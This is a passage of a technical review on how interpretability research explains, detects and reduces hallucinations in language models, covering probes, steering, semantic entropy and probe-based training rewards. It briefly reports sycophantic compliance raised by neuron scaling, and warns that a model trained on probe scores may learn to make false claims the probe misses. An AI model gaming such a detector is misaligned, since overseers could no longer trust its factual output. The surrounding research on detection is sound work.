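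Batson's name activated the "unknown name" features and none of the identified "known answer" features, so the "can't answer" features stayed active by default. Karpathy's name activated several "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's had. That was apparently enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model produced the most plausible completion, a celebrated paper from Karpathy's field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

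Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model has stored a particular fact. Someone can appear on thousands of web pages while the title of his second paper appears on three. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a related case in which the model, prompted in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering with the recognition features worked on this false association just as it did on true ones. If the Karpathy case is typical, this kind of failure tends to produce severe hallucinations, because the guess draws on accurate information about the person and so looks right. But that is a single case, and nobody has shown what share of hallucinations arises this way.

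Models also hold some information about the specific question. Ferrando and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers from Gemma 2B, leaving out refusals, and found a feature that was more active before errors. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause investigators have not established. As a classifier, it had an AUROC of 0.73, which is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is chance). The model therefore contained a usable but noisy signal of its errors, yet it still answered. Whether such signals explain the errors is a separate question from how well they detect them.

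### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a statistical procedure to search for a mechanism, whereas the known-entity work started from an idea about what the mechanism should be. They collected correct and hallucinated answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from six open models. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to the total output of its layer while the model was producing the answer itself. They then trained a classifier to recognise hallucinations from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to exactly zero. The H-Neurons are those left with positive weights, which are more active during hallucinations.

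The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, it was right on 83.6% of TriviaQA answers, against 65.2% for a classifier built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name, it was right 95.9% of the time, against 58.2% for random neurons. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier did worse than random neurons on the invented things, at 43.1% against 50.6%. Random neurons from Mistral 7B, another open model, reached 80.9% on that test, which suggests that the relevant information is spread widely through the network.

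Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), to adopt misleading statements from the prompt, to drop a correct answer when the user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. This conclusion would fit the argument that models guess because training rewards answering over admitting ignorance. It also fits their finding that the neurons still predicted hallucinations in the base models, before any post-training.

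The effects were modest, however. The compliance rate rose by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 points in the three larger ones. If the relationship were linear, silencing the neurons entirely would lower compliance by only two or three points, but it wasn't always linear.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two four-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical variant MedGemma. Detection still worked. Using between four and nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, the classifier scored 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always or never got right.

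The selected neurons were not special, though. Of the 22 that the procedure picked for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it had left out. A procedure designed to select as few neurons as possible will keep only one of two correlated neurons, more or less arbitrarily, and this seems to have happened here. When Cavus and colleagues reran the procedure on resampled data, it picked noticeably different neurons, and no neuron appeared in the selections for all three datasets.

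They also tested whether silencing the neurons would help, but both models became less accurate. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on the biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant, which the researchers take as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. Some of the lost accuracy may be harmless, because the grading counted refusals as wrong, so a model that declined more often would also score lower. Without separate counts of refusals and false answers, the experiment provides no evidence that silencing H-Neurons reduces hallucination.

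### Supplied text against stored knowledge

A model answering from a document draws on both the document and what it learned in training, and the two can conflict. *ReDeEP* (2024) links each source to a type of component. Copying heads are attention heads that carry over information from the document, and knowledge FFNs are feed-forward blocks that add information the model has stored. In hallucinated answers, the copying heads made poorer use of the document and the knowledge FFNs added more stored information than when the model had already learned the right answer.

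The paper's proposed remedy, AARF, applies this finding by multiplying the output of the copying heads by a factor above 1 and that of the knowledge FFNs by a factor below 1. This suits tasks that require faithfulness to a document, such as summarising a contract, but it would make the output worse if the document were wrong and the model's memory right.

Silencing H-Neurons is meant to make a model rely less on its prompt. In one test that Gao and colleagues used, a model fails if it adopts a false statement about Marie Curie from the prompt. No fixed setting can serve both this purpose and that of making a model rely more on its prompt, so a developer has to decide first whether the prompt or the model's own knowledge should take precedence.

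### Steering towards the truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to steer models towards true answers. They trained a probe on each of a model's attention heads to separate true from false answers, then selected the heads with the most accurate probes. Each time the model produced a token, they shifted those heads' outputs in the "true" direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early open chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Larger shifts made answers more truthful but less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehoods on that test by saying little.

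DoLa, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced, leaves the activations alone and changes how the system picks the next token. It reads off a prediction from an early layer as well as from the last one, and scores each plausible token by

log(probability at the last layer / probability at the early layer).

DoLa assumes that later layers add factual knowledge to a generic first guess. In the bridge example, the final probabilities were 0.40 for 1931 and 0.35 for 1932. If an early layer gave them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.33, their DoLa scores would be 0.69 and 0.06, turning a near tie into a clear preference for 1931. DoLa improved the performance of LLaMA-family models on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points. Because it can only amplify what the later layers contribute, it can't help when the model never learned the date, and it may strengthen a false memory.

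Both results come from models that are now several generations old and from a test of misconceptions, which are only one kind of hallucination. In the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) writes that steering offers precise control without retraining, but that it needs high-quality directions and it is unclear how well it generalises.

The simpler alternatives to steering are to ask the model for the behaviour in the prompt or to train it further. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the three approaches on two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make the model's answers express a given concept, and the score combined how well the answers expressed it, how well they followed the user's instruction, and how fluent they were. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came next, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive.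 The concepts weren't about truthfulness, so this result doesn't settle how the methods compare on hallucination, but it does mean that a steering method should be compared with a well-written prompt before anyone claims it works better.

Fine-tuning also works well in the case where interpretability has shown its effect most clearly. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline by default, which is why the model won't name Michael Batkin's sport, and a familiar name overrides this default. Steering with a fixed push applies whether or not the name is familiar. The push that made Gemma decline nearly every question about unknown names also made it decline a question it could answer, so a system that always applied the push would lose most of its coverage. To be useful, the push has to depend on the question, for instance on a probe's reading.

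### Invented buttons on web pages

The most detailed recent test of steering against hallucination is in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026). It concerns agents, systems in which a language model acts step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was given tasks on live websites. At each step the prompt listed the available actions, with an instruction in capital letters not to output any others. Any action not on the list counted as hallucinated. In one case, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search field that wasn't among its options, when it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

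The model invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions across 300 tasks, so an emphatic prompt was not enough for a model of this size. The researchers then tried two kinds of repair. The first was the reweighting that *ReDeEP* suggests, which strengthens attention heads and weakens feed-forward blocks. The second was steering. They trained a probe to separate valid from hallucinated actions and pushed the activations towards its "valid" side when the model began to name the page element.

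The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that in each prompt format 326 of every 1,000 actions are hallucinated without intervention.

| Intervention | Hallucinated actions repaired | Valid actions broken | Hallucinated actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 326 |
| Best reweighting of components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| Steering, strength 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 95 |
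| Steering, strength 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 371 |
| Steering, strength 80 | 0% | 96.9% | 979 |
| Steering, strength 40, new list format | 58.1% | 7.0% | 184 |

At the right strength, steering removed about 70% of the hallucinations after allowing for the valid actions it broke. At one and a half times that strength it did more harm than good, and at twice that strength it ruined nearly everything. Changing the list of actions from JSON format to numbered lines cut the repair rate by 27 percentage points on the same websites and tasks. The direction the probe had learned evidently depended partly on the prompt's layout. A developer would have to retune the method after each such change, and might not notice that it had stopped working well.

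The sample was also small. All the repair rates for the original format are multiples of 1/41, so 85.4% probably means that 35 of 41 hallucinated actions were repaired. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 72% to 93%. The 85.4% is also probably a little too high, because it is the best result from 30 combinations of layer, position and strength.

A repaired action is on the list, but it may still be useless for the task. A simpler safeguard is an ordinary program that rejects any action that isn't on the list. Steering would be more valuable where no such list exists, as with birthdays or paper titles, but there it is also harder to collect the labelled examples that a probe needs.

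### How much of the behaviour these methods explain

Steering can work without an explanation of why the model went wrong, and Aghzal and colleagues mostly failed to find one. A probe could predict a hallucinated action from the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any tokens, with a score of 0.80 on the same scale as AUROC. In the later layers, the likeliest next words converged on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore", often after the Chinese word for "search" had appeared. The model seems to form a generic plan and then name the button the plan requires, whether or not the page has one.

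But the researchers couldn't trace that plan to particular components. Disturbing single components produced invalid actions, but these were mostly nonsense, unlike the sensible-sounding buttons the model invents by itself. The researchers showed that the list of actions influenced the choice of "Search", but not which property of the list was responsible. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features didn't help either. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions had no evident connection to the behaviour, possibly because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text rather than records of agents at work.

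The methods do better on simpler prompts, but their explanations are still far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are among the successes, and they say that even these captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce appears in each graph as error terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. But Ferrando and colleagues found that recognising a name changes these patterns.

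In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are suited to the safety failures that behavioural testing misses. The best-supported explanation of hallucination covers short factual questions about named people and things, in a handful of models, none of them among the most capable of 2026. There is no comparable explanation for a long report with one false claim, or for a summary that departs from its source halfway through.

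## Detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activity

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows why the model gave a false answer. It needs a signal that tends to differ between true and false answers, and it has to read that signal before anyone relies on the answer. Some detectors use the model's activations, while others sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary.

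### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest detector that reads activations is a linear probe. Researchers usually build one in five steps.

1. They have the model answer a few hundred to several thousand questions.
2. They compare each answer with a reference answer and label it 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true.
3. They record the activations at one layer and one token of each answer, which gives a list h of a few thousand numbers.
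4. They fit a classifier, which learns a list of weights w and a constant b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is high for false answers and low for true ones. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. They choose a threshold using answers the classifier did not train on. The system raises an alarm whenever p exceeds it.

Most studies score detectors by AUROC. Suppose a probe gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four true answers the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a false answer with a true one, and the false answer scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would catch two of the three false answers and wrongly flag one true answer. A threshold of 0.35 would catch all three and still wrongly flag only one. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it covers every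 threshold at once and doesn't depend on how common false answers are, but a user can't tell from it how many of the flagged answers will actually be false.

The choice of token in the third step matters. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes two common positions, one just before the answer begins and one at the answer's second-last token. A reading before the answer lets the system decline without writing anything, but it can't depend on which answer the model then samples. In the bridge example, the reading would be the same whether the model answered 1931 or 1932.

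Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a better position for the probe. They tested four small open models on ten datasets, training probes at every layer and at many tokens. The signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the chat version of Mistral 7B, moving the probe from the last token to the end of the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics questions. The gain was much smaller for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, from 0.81 to 0.83. The method also needs a second model to locate the exact answer, and locating it is easy when the answer is a capital city but harder when it is an essay.

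### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples. It is designed to detect confabulations, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, G12D, depending only on random sampling.

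The method first samples several answers to the same question, ten in most of the experiments. A language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would share a group. Finally, the method computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates P(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of the sampled answers that fall in the group, which works about as well and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

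In the table, the simpler version is applied to ten invented answers about the bridge, which opened in 1931.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1931 four times, 1932 three times, three other years once each | 1.42 |
| 1931 nine times, 1932 once | 0.33 |
| 1932 ten times | 0 |

The grouping matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If all ten answers gave the same year in different sentences, entropy computed over the exact wording would be ln 10, or 2.30, wrongly indicating high uncertainty. Grouping can also go wrong. In one test, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the method raised a false alarm because it put these in separate groups.

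Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a probe. The comparison doesn't show whether semantic entropy or probing is better, because the probe was trained on only 400 examples per dataset and used the model's final hidden state, which later work found to be a poor choice.

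The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. A model that has learned the wrong year will repeat it every time, and semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to detect such errors. Answering twice and declining if the answers disagree misses them for the same reason, and a user who checks an answer by asking again will also be misled.

Probes don't rely on disagreement between answers, so they might catch these errors, but the evidence is discouraging. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained probes to recognise each pattern from the activations behind a single answer. The probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half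 the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

The activations contained information that the model's answers did not reflect. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick the best of the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The gain was minimal where the model was already mostly right.

Semantic entropy also takes a lot of compute, because the system has to generate about ten answers to check one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict, from a single pass, whether semantic entropy would be high. Like semantic entropy, the probe needs no true-or-false labels, because its training target is the entropy. It also shares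 semantic entropy's weakness, since even a perfect prediction of the entropy would not flag a model that always gives the same wrong answer, such as 1932.

### Checking an answer against its source

When a model answers from a supplied document, a detector can check whether the model used the document. *Lookback Lens* (2024) does this with attention weights, which measure how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. For every head and every new token, it compares two averages, which *LEMON* (2026) sets out: the attention per token of the prompt, A_prompt, and the attention per token of the answer so far, A_answer. The lookback ratio is

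A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_answer).

Suppose the prompt has 800 tokens and the answer so far has 40. If an attention head puts 95% of its attention on the prompt and the rest on the answer, its average attention per token is 0.0012 for the prompt and 0.00125 for the answer. The prompt average divided by the sum of the two averages gives a ratio of 0.49. If the head puts only 60% of its attention on the prompt, the ratio falls to 0.07. A low ratio means that the head gives more attention per token to the model's own text than to the source, which is more common in hallucinations. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples combines the ratios from all heads to detect hallucinations. The classifier can also guide generation by choosing the best of eight candidate passages, but this doesn't help if all eight are wrong.

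This method and most probes use the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, so outsiders can't apply them to closed commercial models. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this problem by using a second model, the observer, which reads the source, the question and the finished answer without generating text. The detector averages the observer's activations over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compresses the average to 512 numbers and passes them to a linear classifier.

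Rathmayr and colleagues trained the classifier on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others. The AUROC was 0.879 with an observer of 3 billion parameters and 0.894 with one of 14 billion. Averaging the larger observer's score with the score from LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported spans in the text, raised the AUROC to 0.924, one of the strongest detection results of 2026. The larger observer alone takes about a fifth of a second per response, and running both detectors takes somewhat longer.

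Asking the observers directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. Every observer's activations were much more informative than its reply, though the test used only one untuned prompt, and better wording might narrow the gap.

The 0.924 is somewhat inflated. RAGTruth contains responses from six models, whose hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%, so a detector can raise its score just by recognising text from the worse models. Computing the AUROC separately for each model and averaging the results gives 0.857 for the probe and 0.896 for the combination. On GPT-4's responses alone, they score 0.811 and 0.872. All six models date from 2023, and nobody knows how well the detector would catch the rarer errors of a 2026 model.

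### Finding the false parts of a long answer

A single score for a long answer has limited use because most long answers mix true and false claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

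The training data came from open models, which wrote detailed answers to thousands of questions about science, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then looked up each entity in the answers on the web and labelled it as supported or not. Entities it couldn't verify counted as hallucinated.

The probe applies the same formula as before to each token. In the phrase "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so training encourages the probe to give a high score to at least one token of a false entity and low scores to all tokens of a true one. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights.

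The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first figure is the AUROC, and the second is the share of false items the detector catches at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
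| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

The probes did best on every test for this model. Their results on medical answers are the most impressive because the training data contained no HealthBench prompts. Their advantage is smaller on short answers from a smaller model. On TriviaQA, a simple measure of the uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities scored 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

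The LoRA probe has the drawback of changing the model it monitors. Obeso and colleagues found that adding a penalty for changes in the output kept the 8B model's behaviour almost intact while the AUROC stayed at 0.89. All of these probes are also poorly suited to detecting false claims about real things. For example, an answer that attributes a ruling to the wrong judge contains no invented entity if that judge is real.

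### Whether the scores measure hallucination

A detector's test score is reliable only if the labels it is tested against are accurate. Many studies of short answers have used labels based on ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference, and treated any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination. This penalises long answers. Suppose the reference is "1931" and the model writes "The bridge opened to traffic in the spring of 1931 after four years of work". The answer is right, but only one of its 15 words matches, so its ROUGE score is 0.125 and it is labelled a hallucination. As a result, a detector that only responds to answer length will score well.

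*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of labels can change a detector's score. It tested six detectors that need no labelled examples, first with ROUGE labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with human annotators. One of the detectors, perplexity, measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score, though the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

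Semantic entropy's performance declined less. Its average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. But it was not much better than simply measuring the average length of several sampled answers. With example answers in the prompt and GPT-4o mini's labels, semantic entropy scored 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, while average length scored 0.72 and 0.71.

*The Illusion of Progress* didn't test supervised probes, and response length explains little of the best recent result, from Rathmayr and colleagues. Their probe's AUROC on RAGTruth fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared only responses of similar length. Length alone scored 0.664.

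Some datasets make detection too easy in other ways. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a crude comparison of the two texts scored 0.98 without using any data from a model. The researchers' own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

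On HaluBench, where models also wrote freely, two kinds of supervised probe averaged 0.88 across twelve models. Most detectors trained without labels scored below 0.70 for the main model, Llama 3.3 70B. But the crude text comparison scored 0.77, so wording may account for part of the probes' success even there.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that no detector based on activations works on RAGTruth, where they report scores near chance. This conflicts with the results from *Grounding Probes* and with their own table, which lists one detector at 0.78. The most likely explanation is that they had too little training data. They trained on 400 of their 500 RAGTruth responses, and their probe took 49,164 numbers as input for each response. A classifier with so many inputs and so few examples can memorise its training set without learning anything general. Even with 15,090 examples, Rathmayr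 and colleagues' probes scored no higher than 0.851 until they limited how closely the classifier could fit the data.

Using a language model as the judge improves the labels but doesn't make them reliable. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered 37 models and found that many metrics disagreed with human judgement, with GPT-4 doing best overall. Obeso and colleagues measured errors in their own labelling by inserting 904 mistakes into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

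Those error rates would be a serious problem for a very accurate model. If 50 of 1,000 entities were false, the labelling would mark about 190 as hallucinated, and only 40 of those would really be false. Most of the "hallucinated" labels used to train a probe would therefore be wrong. The problem is less severe for the models in the study because they produced false entities more often.

### Transfer to new tasks and models

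Probes transfer between models better than between tasks. Obeso and colleagues used detectors built on one model to check answers written by another, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the detector's own model. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six RAGTruth models out of the training data, performance fell by at most about 0.02. But every detector in Obeso and colleagues' test did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text contains facts that the detector's model hasn't learned.

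Probes are less reliable on tasks they weren't trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most results were above chance, but the probes rarely beat a simple measure that uses only the scores the model gives its output tokens, so the results may not show that models represent truth the same way in every task. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia has probably learned something about recalling facts, which is little help in judging whether a model has correctly identified the tone of a film review.

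The length of the answers used for training also matters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, no matter how many short examples the researchers added. The loss was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

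Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, trained only on RAGTruth, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering part, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Length may partly explain the high question-answering scores, since hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer. The low summary scores are more worrying because RAGTruth also contains summaries, so changing the dataset removed much of the signal even though the task was nominally the same.

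*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether probes work better when they read features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. Each feature is supposed to correspond to one concept, which could make the probes more general. The tests covered a large set of classification tasks, including some with little data or with distribution shift. The advantages reported earlier disappeared when the comparison used stronger ordinary probes, and the feature-based probes performed poorly under distribution shift. The researchers acknowledge that further work on these probes could change the result. For now, the features are more useful for suggesting why a detector fires than for making it more accurate.

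### How many alarms are right

Even a detector that transfers perfectly can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will flag 40 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims caught and f the share of true claims wrongly flagged, then

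share of alarms that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

*HalluScan* (2026) and most other studies call this share precision, and call r recall. In the next table, the detector is the same and only how often the model is wrong changes.

| False claims per 1,000 | Alarms | Alarms that are right | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 89% | 100 |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 40 |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 |
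| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row, but as models hallucinate less, a larger share of its alarms are false. Users who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the detector. For half its alarms to be correct when 5% of claims are false, it would have to flag only 4.2% of true claims instead of 10%.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probe on RAGTruth and reported F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With a threshold of 0.5, F1 was 0.76 across all six models, where 35% of responses contained a hallucination. F1 fell to 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where about 10% of responses contained one. A different threshold for those two models would probably recover some of the drop, but a developer needs labelled examples from the new setting to choose one.

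Long answers make false alarms even more likely. If a report contains 20 true claims and the detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one. A system that stopped at the first alarm would therefore interrupt most error-free reports of this length.

Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on how the system uses the flags. If it runs a web search on each flagged claim, it can find 40 of the 50 false claims by checking only 135 of the 1,000 claims. If it deletes every flagged claim, the share of false claims falls from 5% to 1.2%, but the system also loses 95 true claims. If a developer uses the probe's scores as a reward in training, the model may learn to make false claims that the probe misses.

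Withholding answers sacrifices more correct ones when the questions are difficult. Obeso and colleagues found this when they used their probes to decide when Llama 3.3 70B should decline to answer SimpleQA questions. Without the probes, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers considered too many for practical use.

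## Using internal signals to train models

Withholding doubtful answers after a model has written them also loses many correct ones. Training could instead change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, each response is scored, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can compare a mathematics answer with the solution or run a piece of code. A program can't check long factual answers in these ways, so an expert or a language model with a search tool has to look up the claims. Rewards based on a model's stated confidence also require this checking, because they depend on which answers were right.

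In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a cheap substitute for the fact-checker. All of them work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. They estimate that scoring every response with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a web search would have cost $344,064 in search fees over 300 training steps (32,768 responses per step at 3.5 cents each). Scoring with the probes cost about $3,818 in computing time, roughly 90 times less.

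That comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and then graded about 660,000 attempts to repair false ones. At 3.5 cents per search, the labels cost roughly $58,000. With this cost included, the first training run is five to six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout. The cost advantage grows with each later run that reuses the probes.

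### From a flagged claim to a reward

The model was Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 that Obeso and colleagues built to draw out long, detailed answers. Gemini found about 65 checkable claims in each answer, labelled 65.5% of them as supported and 22.9% as unsupported, and could not classify the rest as either. Prasad and colleagues used these labels and grades to train four probes, which are small attention networks and so more flexible than linear probes. The system works in five steps.

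1. A localisation probe reads Gemma's activations and marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. A separate prompt tells the model that a grader has questioned the claim. The model chooses to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short passage doing so.
4. One of two reward probes, for corrections or for retractions, estimates the probability that the passage resolves the error.
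5. During training, the model writes 32 such passages for each flagged claim. Training makes the passages that score above the group's average more likely.

In use, the system can insert the passage after the flagged claim, and the model continues its answer from there. For the bridge, the result might read "The bridge opened in 1932 … actually, let me check that. It opened in 1931." In a real case, the model wrote that in 2005 the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business. The decision actually came in 2019. The inserted passage said that the model wasn't aware of a purchase blocked that year and advised the reader to check the source.

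The reward also depends on the passage's form, which an unmodified Gemma judges. An unreadable passage scores −0.2, while one that is vague or stands by the claim scores 0. For the others,

correction reward = probe's estimate,

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe's estimate − λ),

with the estimate, after any subtraction, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty λ rises when more than 40% of the passages are retractions and falls when fewer are. If λ is 0.1, an estimate of 0.8 earns 0.80 for a correction but only 0.455 for a retraction.

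Without such a handicap, the model would probably learn only to retract, because retracting is far easier than correcting. Before training, 14.7% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. After 60 training steps, the model retracted about half of the hallucinations that the detector caught and corrected fewer than 3%. By step 360, it corrected 16.5% and retracted 36%.

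### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new questions about biography, medicine, law and citations. They report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, measured as false claims per answer. Their full results, averaged over three runs, show what produced the reduction.

The untrained model made 17.5 false claims per answer. Training alone lowered this to 15.8, which accounts for 10 percentage points of the 58% total reduction. When the system also inserted passages into the text, the number of false claims the model made fell to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 points. The passages resolved a net 2.2 of those claims, leaving 7.4 and accounting for the last 12.5 points.

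The next table compares this with the other conditions. The figures are percentage-point reductions relative to the untrained model without any passages, mostly calculated from the full results and rounded. "Best of 32" means the system generates 32 passages for each flagged claim, takes the action that appears in most of them, and inserts the passage the reward probe scores highest.

| System | Changed behaviour | Effect of passages on later text | Claims directly resolved | Total |
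|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, passages inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Fine-tuned on the probes' training data, passages inserted | −1 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
| Trained with probe rewards, passages kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained with probe rewards, passages inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| The same, with best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 12.5 | 58 |

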